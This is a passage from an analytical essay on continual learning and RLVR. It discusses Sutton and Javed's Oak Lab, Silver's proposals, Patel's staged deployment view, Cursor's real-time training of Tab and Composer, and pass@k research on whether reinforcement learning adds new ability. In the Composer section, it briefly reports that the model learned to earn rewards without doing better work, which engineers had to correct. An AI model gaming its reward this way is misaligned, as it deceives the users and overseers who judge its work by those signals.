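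The hypothesis gives a convincing reason why no training set can cover every workplace, but it does not show that the missing part has to go into the weights. Even if the world is immense, the habits of one company may fit into a few million tokens. To rule out in-context learning, Sutton also needs to show that a model cannot hold those habits in its context, or cannot use them well once they are there, and the size of the world doesn't establish either.

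The hypothesis explains why Sutton opposes synthetic data, which is training data generated by programs or other models. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, suggested that such data could take AI companies past the limits of internet data. Sutton called this "a big mistake". He said that a program that generates data describes a small world, and that the description will be wrong in ways that matter. It will leave out the friction and wear in a drone's motors, and it cannot include what the people in the room are thinking.

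Javed complained instead that some data can make a model worse, so somebody has to decide which data are good. Huang proposed judging data by the loss curve, the record of how a model's errors fall during training. Javed asked who would generate the data if the engineers at all the AI companies went on holiday. To teach a drone to navigate by echolocation, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what useful training data looked like. A drone that could learn from its own flights would not need experts to do this first.

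AlphaProof succeeded with machine-translated problems, so Sutton's objection does not hold in every case. It is stronger outside mathematics, where the generator has to imitate something that nobody fully understands.

Huang's best counterexample was self-driving cars. Several of the newer companies train mostly in simulation, then adjust the system for real roads, and find that this works well. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator. The engineers had presumably built one, trained a car in it, found that the car behaved unacceptably on real roads, corrected the simulator and started again. In that process the engineers learn from the differences between simulation and reality, and the car only gets a better simulator to practise in. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen once the car is driving.

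Neither of them denied that the process produces cars that work. Javed's point was that it suits only problems for which somebody will pay a large team of engineers. Common office tasks may well justify that expense, given what companies already spend on training environments, but one customer's unusual build does not.

Javed does not object to simulation, but thinks agents should practise in simulators they have made themselves. An agent would learn a model of the world from its own experience, use it to plan, and correct it when a prediction failed, without needing an engineer to notice the error. Researchers who accept the big world hypothesis also need artificial worlds for their experiments. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar et al., 2024) proposes two criteria for environments that reflect the complexity of continual learning in practice but are small enough for quick tests.

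### Whether imitation is a good place to start

As a compromise, Patel suggested to Sutton that imitating human text gives a model a prior, a set of reasonable first approaches to a problem. The model then gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those. Sutton rejected this, arguing that a prior is an initial belief about the truth and that language models have no truth for the belief to be about.

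That argument applies to a pretrained model alone, but a verifier adds the missing feedback. If the model is inclined to fix a bug in a certain way, tests can check whether the fix works. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could already solve some competition problems when reinforcement learning began, so the algorithm had early successes to reinforce.

Sutton also argued that imitation plays little part in how animals learn. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic, which has so many steps that nobody could reason it out alone, so each generation has to copy it from its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small thing on top of trial and error. Javed later added that copying the exact movements of Sutton's mouth would not produce the same word, because their bodies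 differ. This point is strong for bodies but weaker for text, because a model can reproduce an engineer's command exactly and the computer will respond in the same way.

Sutton's remaining argument draws on the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he observed that methods that improve with more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods that rely on human knowledge. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge isn't bad in principle but has always been bad in practice, because researchers get locked into that approach. He admitted that this explanation was speculation.

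By 2026 the two founders of Oak Lab were more accommodating. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should be "friends". Javed said developers could do as much pretraining and post-training as they liked, provided the model kept learning while people used it. In principle, this leaves little difference between their view and Patel's.

Javed accepts pretraining as a stage, but he doubts that anyone can take an existing model and simply start updating it with the algorithms Oak Lab has in mind. Those algorithms learn how to learn while they learn the subject matter, so a developer would have to train a new model with them from the beginning.

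### The era of experience

In a 2025 essay, Sutton and David Silver describe what a system that learned from the world would be like. They expect it to differ from current models in four ways.

In this view, agents would learn from long streams of experience instead of short episodes. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and activity for months, and accept a step that had no immediate benefit because it helped later. A training environment, by contrast, returns to its starting state after every attempt.

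The agents would also act on and observe their surroundings directly. Besides exchanging text with people, an agent might run code, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn from grounded rewards, such as a language student's exam results or a measured level of carbon dioxide. These rewards can also come from people, as long as the person reports a consequence, such as whether a cake tasted good. So human feedback can report results as well as opinions. A user who gives a thumbs down because an agent's work that week caused trouble is reporting an effect, unlike a crowd worker who compares two answers that nobody has used.

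Finally, the agents would plan from their own experience as well as from human patterns of thought. An AI trained to imitate the reasoning of a thousand years ago might explain a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on the reasoning of three hundred years ago would use Newtonian mechanics. People got past those ideas by making predictions and running experiments. An agent could do the same with a world model that it corrected when a prediction was wrong. For example, the model could predict how a user's sleep would change after the agent recommended joining a gym.

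The essay also distinguishes simulation from reality. Earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered Go, poker and StarCraft, which are closed problems with one precisely defined reward. They never progressed to open-ended problems, where many things matter and most of them are hard to define. Most current training environments are still simulations in this sense. A copy of Excel with a reference solution is a closed problem with a single reward, and each environment remains one even if a developer buys thousands of different ones.

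Real work needs some way to choose among many possible rewards, and the essay sketches one. A neural network produces the reward, r, from two inputs:

r = f(what happens between the agent, the user and the environment; the user's goal)

If the user asks to get fitter, the function f might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps into a reward r, which the agent learns to increase. The user also says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts f. If the user reports being exhausted, for instance, f could give less weight to steps and more to sleep. A small amount of human feedback would then direct a large amount of learning from measurements. Silver and Sutton suggest this as one possible approach but do not test it, and they say that it would not guarantee perfect alignment.

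Proponents of this view also acknowledge that learning in the world is slow. A new drug still needs trials, however quickly an AI designs it. A developer can run a thousand copies of a repository overnight, but it takes months to find out whether a health assistant's advice worked.

The essay is much more favourable to current methods than Sutton is when speaking for himself. It praises coding systems that run their code and observe the results, so it counts compiler feedback as a move towards experience. It counts early agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface as another, and allows language models to help choose actions during planning. It also states that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. Fifteen months later, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new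 ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. Silver's co-authorship may explain some of the difference, and the companies the two have since founded suggest that they do disagree.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, the AI startup of the games programmer John Carmack. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with present technology, because storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He said it could become possible in five to ten years.

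The algorithms at Richard Sutton's new lab learn without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The agent would use each experience as it arrived, which is nearly the opposite of practising a thousand times on identical copies of a repository. It would also learn only from its own experience. Javed accepts that Cursor's autocomplete model learns continually, but considers pooling data from many users inefficient.

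An agent that learns from everything as it happens will also encounter a lot of noise, a problem Oak Lab addresses in its first research post. According to The Next Web, standard training methods attribute each error to all the weights, so the network partly learns the noise. The lab's method, NetworkIDBD, learns which signals are predictive and gives credit only to those. In the lab's tests, it found the real pattern where a standard method did not. These results are evidence about only one of the many components an agent needs to do a job.

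Sutton described the rest of the design in *The Oak Architecture*, an abstract for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Every part of the system learns continually, and the system keeps creating its own abstractions. In the outline by the blogger galtay, the agent generates new features of its situation, ranks them, sets itself a problem for each of the best ones, learns to solve these problems, learns what the solutions lead to, and uses the results to plan. By Sutton's own estimate, included in the outline, some steps must wait for reliable continual learning in deep networks, and for others there are "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". In a lecture in Singapore, reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton said that most existing reinforcement learning algorithms still cannot learn continually.

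Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is far better funded. It dates from November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026 after leaving Google DeepMind. Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. Stanciuc reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026) that in June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. By September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that beat top players at StarCraft II.

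*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, gives the fullest description of its plan. Huang and Lin also conducted the Sequoia interview with Sutton and Javed. Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining or imitation. This is stricter about human data than Sutton and Javed were in 2026, since Javed is willing to keep human text. But the superlearner is to learn "in a world built to teach it", which sounds like a very large training environment. If so, Silver's company still relies on a human-built world, which Sutton and Javed want to do without.

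## The view that environments come first and working experience second

Sutton and Silver would each build a new kind of agent, while Patel would keep companies' existing language models and add a second stage to their training. In the June 2026 essay, Patel argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards produces an agent that can make sense of an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and continue after a setback. Such an agent is competent enough to be deployed on real work, including work unlike anything in its training, and that work then becomes the main source of further improvement.

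Patel draws an analogy with pretraining, which produced models that were poor agents but knew enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into better ones. RLVR would prepare models for learning on the job in the same way. Patel expects an agent to improve first at tasks close to those it practised in environments, then at tasks close to those, until it can do many things that no program can check.

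Patel thinks the second stage is necessary because real work reveals information that exists nowhere else. A training environment can't show what happens inside the organisations that use a model, what people use it for, or which mistakes it tends to make there. Patel compares current models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship and gets more and more classroom case studies instead. By Patel's estimate, AI labs already use 30% to 50% of their computing to serve users, but this does almost nothing to improve the models.

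Patel is a little unfair to call this a waste, because serving users brings in the money that pays for training, and some of the resulting data reaches later models, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's coding model Composer 2, explains that when usage was low, the company borrowed chips that were serving the previous version and used them for the new model's practice attempts. But Patel is right that the model doing the work normally learns nothing from it.

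### Does the proposal escape Patel's own dilemma?

Six months earlier, Patel (2025) had been much more critical of training environments. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that people who expect human-level AI soon and also welcome the growth of RLVR face a dilemma. Either models will soon learn on the job, and there is no point in paying suppliers to teach them Excel and web browsers in advance, or they won't, and general AI is not close. People don't have to practice using every piece of software they might one day need, so a system that does must lack some ability that people have.

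One of two replies Patel considered is that the environments are a means of building an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that had defeated people for decades. This objection is weak, since AlphaProof found Olympiad proofs without learning anything like the way a child does. Patel's better objection is that companies pay to train models on office work such as making PowerPoint slides, which an automated researcher doesn't need to do.

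The other reply is that the cost of training can be spread over many customers. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but not for skills specific to one workplace. At a dinner Patel attended, a biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that nobody can afford to build a separate training pipeline for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for each new small task.

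The staged proposal escapes the dilemma because a model might learn slowly on the job, and only if it is already fairly good at the work. Training in environments would then make it good enough to be given the job and learn from it. The dilemma depends on the assumption that a model either learns on the job as readily as a person or doesn't learn there at all.

Cursor's experience supports this view. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that people don't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback to learn from. Cursor therefore cannot train a model from scratch on users' reactions. It first uses simulated tasks to teach the model to reason and call tools, and releases the model only when the team is happy with it.

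A model needs to be competent when it starts work, which justifies teaching it to plan, use tools and recover from errors. But this resolves only part of the dilemma, because it doesn't justify buying a thousand tasks about consultants' slides. A model that learned well at work could learn those tasks from the consultants. If companies keep buying them, they probably don't expect to have such a model soon, or don't want to wait for it.

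The proposal also doesn't show that the second stage is near. In December 2025, Patel expected some company to release a feature in 2026 and call it continual learning, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. By June 2026, Patel was describing a possible scenario in which most improvement came from deployment by the end of 2027. Both forecasts could be right if crude learning, applied to a very large number of users, can achieve more than training before release. Cursor already does this kind of learning with many users, so its results are the best available evidence.

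### Cursor Tab

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. SpaceX has since bought the company, and the product is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

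Sometimes even a perfect model could not predict the next edit, because the code so far doesn't contain enough information. Tab should then show nothing, since a wrong suggestion distracts the programmer. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter that scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to show nothing.

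It did this through the reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so it is better than staying silent. Showing one with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so silence is better. A model that maximises this reward will show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above the threshold, although nobody has trained it to estimate that chance. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the suggestion's size and the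 option of jumping to another place in the code.

Tab then learns by a policy gradient method, as GRPO does. Unlike GRPO, it has no group of attempts to compare, because a programmer sees one suggestion and moves on. In this simple version of the reward, each suggestion is instead compared with a fixed standard, the reward of zero for showing no suggestion.

The method correctly estimates how to change the weights only if the current version of the model made the suggestions. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users to collect fresh data. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours, while the developers of most other language models released a new version every few months.

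The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. Most of the gain came from interrupting programmers less often with suggestions they would reject. That is valuable in a tool that runs at every keystroke, but it is a narrow skill, and Tab learns the same thing from every user.

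The basic design is easy to copy. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version built on Continue, a coding assistant. It records an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection when the user makes some other edit or lets ten seconds pass.

### Composer

Composer does longer jobs than Tab. It is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company also trains Composer on real use:

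1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor's data systems collect billions of tokens from these interactions and turn the responses into rewards.
3. The training system works out how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse at anything.
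5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. As with Tab, this speed keeps the data on-policy or close to it. But the rewards are noisy, so Cursor needs large batches of interactions to make progress. Composer also learned ways to earn rewards without doing better work, and the engineers had to notice and correct them.

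Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product. The test covered Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These improvements are small, except in speed. If the changes are relative and users kept 80% of the edits before, they would now keep just under 82%. Small gains could still matter a great deal if every five-hour cycle added one, but Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles produced these figures or whether the gains continued. They also don't give sample sizes or margins of error.

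The test shows that training on users' reactions can improve an agent in real use. This is harder than the Tab case, because an agent's reward has to cover a long series of actions. But the test's measures are probably close to what Cursor was training for, since part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes, so the results provide little evidence of whether Composer became better at programming in general. Shorter waits help users, but a model can become faster without becoming more capable. The post also doesn't compare training on real use with spending the same computing power on more simulated tasks.

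Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks gave Sequoia Capital several reasons why simulated tasks remain more efficient. In simulation, a model can make 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, but a real user provides only one. Simulated attempts and training can also run at the same time, although the data is then slightly outdated, whereas Cursor's training on real use is fully on-policy and leaves chips idle for long periods. Bad attempts in deployment also annoy customers, whereas in simulation they waste some computing power. Dzhulgakov called training on real use a "cherry on top", and Cassano hoped this addition would one day be a large one.

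Later versions of Composer fit this description. Cassano said in spring 2026 that Cursor was still training on real use, but *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes Composer 2's strength to large-scale training in conditions that closely match its intended use. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Cursor started from the open model Kimi K2.5, pretrained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of its agent software.

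Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, credits the next improvement to harder environments, new training methods and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. It doesn't mention real-time training. Cursor may have continued it without saying so, but evidently did not consider it the main reason for the improvement. Cursor's results so far are good evidence that the second stage of Patel's proposal is possible, but they don't show that it can become the main source of progress.

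Tasks may also soon become too long for a five-hour cycle. In March 2026, most users responded to Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and hear from the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished job. Cassano said Cursor was shortening its cycle to make training more stable but would eventually have to lengthen it again.

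### Frequent releases are not the same thing

A company can release new versions often without learning anything from deployment. Lambert (2025) predicted in *What comes next with reinforcement learning* that this would become common. As reinforcement learning runs grow longer, a developer can take a checkpoint from the middle of a run, give it some training on preferences and safety, and release it. Customers see a model that keeps improving, but the improvement may come only from more time in training environments. In true continual learning, by contrast, a model changes because of how it failed at its work.

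Whether a system is learning during deployment therefore depends on where its rewards come from, not on how often new checkpoints are released. Composer's five-hour checkpoints count as deployment learning because users' responses to one checkpoint determine the changes in the next, whereas checkpoints released just as often from a long run on practice repositories would not.

SpaceXAI's Grok models are harder to classify. Cursor helped train Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. Grok 4.5 therefore learned from deployment in a sense, but mostly from the deployment of other models. Grok 4.6 followed in mid-August, the same week that Cursor (2026) announced that its sale to SpaceX was complete. In September, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) described a new, larger base model and a longer reinforcement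 learning run on harder tasks. Because its base model is new, Grok 4.7 can't simply be Grok 4.6 with further training, despite the consecutive version numbers.

### One shared model and many users

Javed said that Tab learns continually but inefficiently because so many users share one model, and his criticism also applies to Composer. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said he wanted to teach his own version of a model something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it should learn.

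The result can be worse than an average of what teams want. Suppose 90% of teams want an agent to make a certain kind of change immediately, and 10% want it to ask first. If the model can't tell the teams apart, training for the highest average reward will push it towards acting immediately every time, rather than nine times out of ten, because that pleases more teams. The smaller group may never get what it wants, even if it complains in every batch.

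The model can avoid this if it can tell which kind of team it is working for. A team might keep a note in its repository asking agents to check before changing the database, and training on many users could teach the model to follow such notes. Sonya Huang of Sequoia described this approach to Javed as keeping common skills in the weights and personal details in the context. Javed agreed that context has a role but thought the weights still had to change. His case is strongest for preferences that nobody has written down.

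Cursor has a technical reason for combining data from many users. Javed explained that updating a whole model on one example causes catastrophic forgetting, and that large batches from many people avoid this. Most uses of AI don't produce such batches, because the learner has only one stream of experience. Patel similarly argues that one session may contain enough for a person to learn from, but not enough to train a model's weights. Patel had not seen any deployed model learn different things for different users.

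There is also a commercial reason. Lambert notes that large AI companies save money by serving many users with few models, so a separate model for each person does not suit them. He thinks open models could make personal versions possible.

Patel's December essay included a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that would combine the two approaches. Specialised agents would learn from doing different jobs, and a central model would then absorb their lessons in batches. Patel expected diminishing returns. The first thousand agents working as consultants might each learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. If so, the lessons that everyone can share will run out first, and much of what remains will be useful to only one customer.

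Learning for one customer would have to work with far less data than Cursor uses now. Tab receives 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours. A programmer who generated 2,000 requests a day would take about 45 years to produce 33 million, while a company with a thousand such programmers would take about 17 days. A model for each organisation therefore looks much more practical than a model for each person. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations and types of work.

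## Whether skills from training environments carry over to real work

A model tailored to one organisation would still start out as a general model that had practised mainly in training environments. The companies' bet and Patel's staged proposal both depend on that practice being useful elsewhere. Researchers have also disputed whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds any ability at all. It might only make a model more reliable at using what it learned in pretraining.

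### New ability or greater reliability

The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 allows so many attempts that it comes close to showing which problems a model can solve at all. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, has a 10% chance per attempt on each of ten problems. After training, it has an 80% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. The averages over the ten problems are:

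| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| After training | 48% | 60% | 60% |

Training has made the model nearly five times as likely to give a correct answer on a single attempt. However, the base model overtakes it at nine attempts, and when someone can collect and check 64 answers, the trained model fails on four problems that the base model solves.

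Nobody knows p in practice, so researchers make n attempts, count the number that are correct, c, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@3 is 1 − 56 ÷ 120, or about 53%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare trained open models with their base versions. The models had between 7 and 32 billion weights, and the tasks covered mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but on the mathematics benchmarks the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. The base version of the largest model led by about nine percentage points on one benchmark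 at k = 128.

The researchers also tracked a single GRPO run that trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
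| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy rose throughout training, while the share of problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts slowly fell. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

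The base model could have guessed some correct answers, since it made hundreds of attempts at mathematics problems with short numerical answers. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that it rarely got right, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky answers are even less likely because a guess will almost never pass a whole suite of tests.

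They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions. It gave them about the same probability as its own most typical solutions, so training seemed to have selected from solutions the base model could already produce. This check used only two problems, with 16 solutions per problem from each model.

They attribute this to language having far too many possible actions for blind exploration. A program can learn Go from random moves, but a random string of tokens is nonsense and earns no reward. The pretrained model's habits make success possible at the start but also limit what training can find, because attempts that depart from them mostly fail. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, did raise a small model's results at every k. It supplied solutions that the small model would not have produced by itself.

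Some of the paper's figures fit its conclusion poorly. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three finished slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256 on the new problems, by at most 0.6 points. On an easier benchmark, all six finished slightly ahead. These margins are too small to prove that the models gained new abilities, but they are hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling. The authors left open whether much longer training would change the result.

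NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) trained a model of only 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. It reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting version could not solve in any number of attempts.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains how the total number of problems a model can solve can fall even as it learns to solve new ones. During training, the study retested problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve a fair number of them, including some from a benchmark not used in training. It also lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains as training continued.

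Part of such a gain could be chance. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row and, without any training, a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in a second set of 256 attempts. Chance is a less likely explanation for the result of the paper's other experiment. When training used only problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time has an 85% chance of meeting that criterion, so the training set probably contained many problems that the model could occasionally solve and learn from.

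Training has nothing to reinforce on problems that the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems that most require new ways of reasoning, and argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks, can get a model past this limit.

Practice on easier problems might help with harder ones by making each step more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that the chance of completing a long piece of reasoning is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it will succeed about once in 27,000 attempts, and a test with 256 attempts will almost certainly record the problem as unsolvable. If practice on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%,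 the model will solve the problem 36% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

On this account, training lets a model solve many more problems but doesn't teach it any new steps. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to define ability by the problems a model can solve or the steps it can take. An employer would presumably define it by the problems.

Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features (recurring patterns of internal activity) that had no measurable connection to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. Both findings can be true, since a model may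 develop some new internal mechanisms without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

By late 2026, the dispute had narrowed. Most of these papers accept that ordinary RLVR mainly makes existing solutions more likely and can lose rare ones. The later work gives good reason to think the base model does not set a fixed limit on what the trained model can solve, and that the result depends on which problems are used and how long training lasts. Developers can also try to prevent the losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method that protects problems the base model solves only occasionally, and most of its advantage over ordinary training came from keeping the model able to solve them.

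Those occasional solutions are useful where a checker can search through many attempts, as in mathematics. The customer with the broken build gets only one attempted fix, so a rise in pass@1 from 10% to 28% helps that customer far more than a five-point fall in pass@256 hurts.

### From checkable problems to open-ended work

During the long training run on Qwen2.5-7B, gains also mostly stopped carrying over after step 150. Until then, the model had improved almost equally on practised and new problems. Over the next 300 steps, it gained 16.4 points on the problems it was practising but only 3.2 on new ones of the same type. Gains may carry over even less to real work, which differs from a training environment much more than one competition problem differs from another.

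More variety should help skills carry over, which is partly why the companies buy environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but carry over less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. A researcher wanted similar tasks that draw on common skills, so that practice on one would help with the next.

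Patel called it an open empirical question whether such training generalises far enough, and suggested some demanding tests. By this standard, a sufficiently general agent placed in Texas politics in 1948 would know better than Lyndon Johnson how he could win a Senate seat, and would advise him accordingly. Given $100 million in 2002, it would build SpaceX.

Patel argued that training does not generalise this well, citing Amodei's remark that models may do worse with long contexts because their developers trained them on shorter ones. Patel took this to mean that practice on short tasks doesn't necessarily prepare a model for long ones. If so, practice on office tasks seems unlikely to prepare a model to build a company.

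Patel admitted that he might be reading too much into the remark, and he probably was. Amodei was talking about the amount of text a model can handle, which is different from the length of a project. An agent that keeps good notes can work for a week with a fairly short context, while one with a huge context can fail within an hour. The remark does show that even a simple change, such as a longer input, can reduce performance when training has not covered it.

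Five months later, Patel's forecasts had changed a great deal, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel recalls that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in autumn 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI systems have also settled hundreds of questions that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

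These proofs go much further beyond human examples than AlphaProof's did, but they are weaker evidence about transfer because a checker can grade proofs. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Progress is therefore uneven even within mathematics. Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without needing those abilities.

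Patel's new forecast hardly depends on skills carrying over from mathematics to other work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel writes that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics in which models are strongest. A developer can try an idea, measure whether it makes training more efficient and keep it if it does, without a new theory. Models that are narrowly good at this would then produce better learning methods, which would produce models with broader abilities.

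Patel rejected a similar argument about an automated AI researcher in December 2025, but has evidently changed position since. People still disagree about how much of AI research a program can check. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. Patel proposes several measures of general progress, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a system trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

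Patel also points out that good learning methods spread. Researchers designed the transformer, the network behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also works for images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming and are now useful in many fields. But transferring a method between fields is different from a trained model carrying its skills to new work. GRPO works for spreadsheets as well as for algebra if somebody supplies spreadsheet tasks, and the companies' critics complain that such tasks have to be supplied.

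Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that models have improved rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, but they see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and performance on open-ended work. They say most attempts to measure how far AI can automate AI research use only tasks that are easy to check. In their first tests, frontier agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

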